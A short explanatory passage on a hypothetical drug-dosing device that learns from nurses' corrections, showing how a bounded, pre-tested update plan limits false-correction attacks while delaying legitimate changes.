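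Suppose a device suggests drug doses and learns from nurses' corrections. Its plan might allow monthly updates that keep each dose within a stated range and pass a test on a fixed set of patient records. An attacker who submits false corrections would then have to promote a wrong dose that is within the range and that the test doesn't detect. The maker also commits to the test before knowing the result, which makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. But if new research shows that the right dose is outside the range, nurses' corrections can't take effect until the maker gets a wider range approved.
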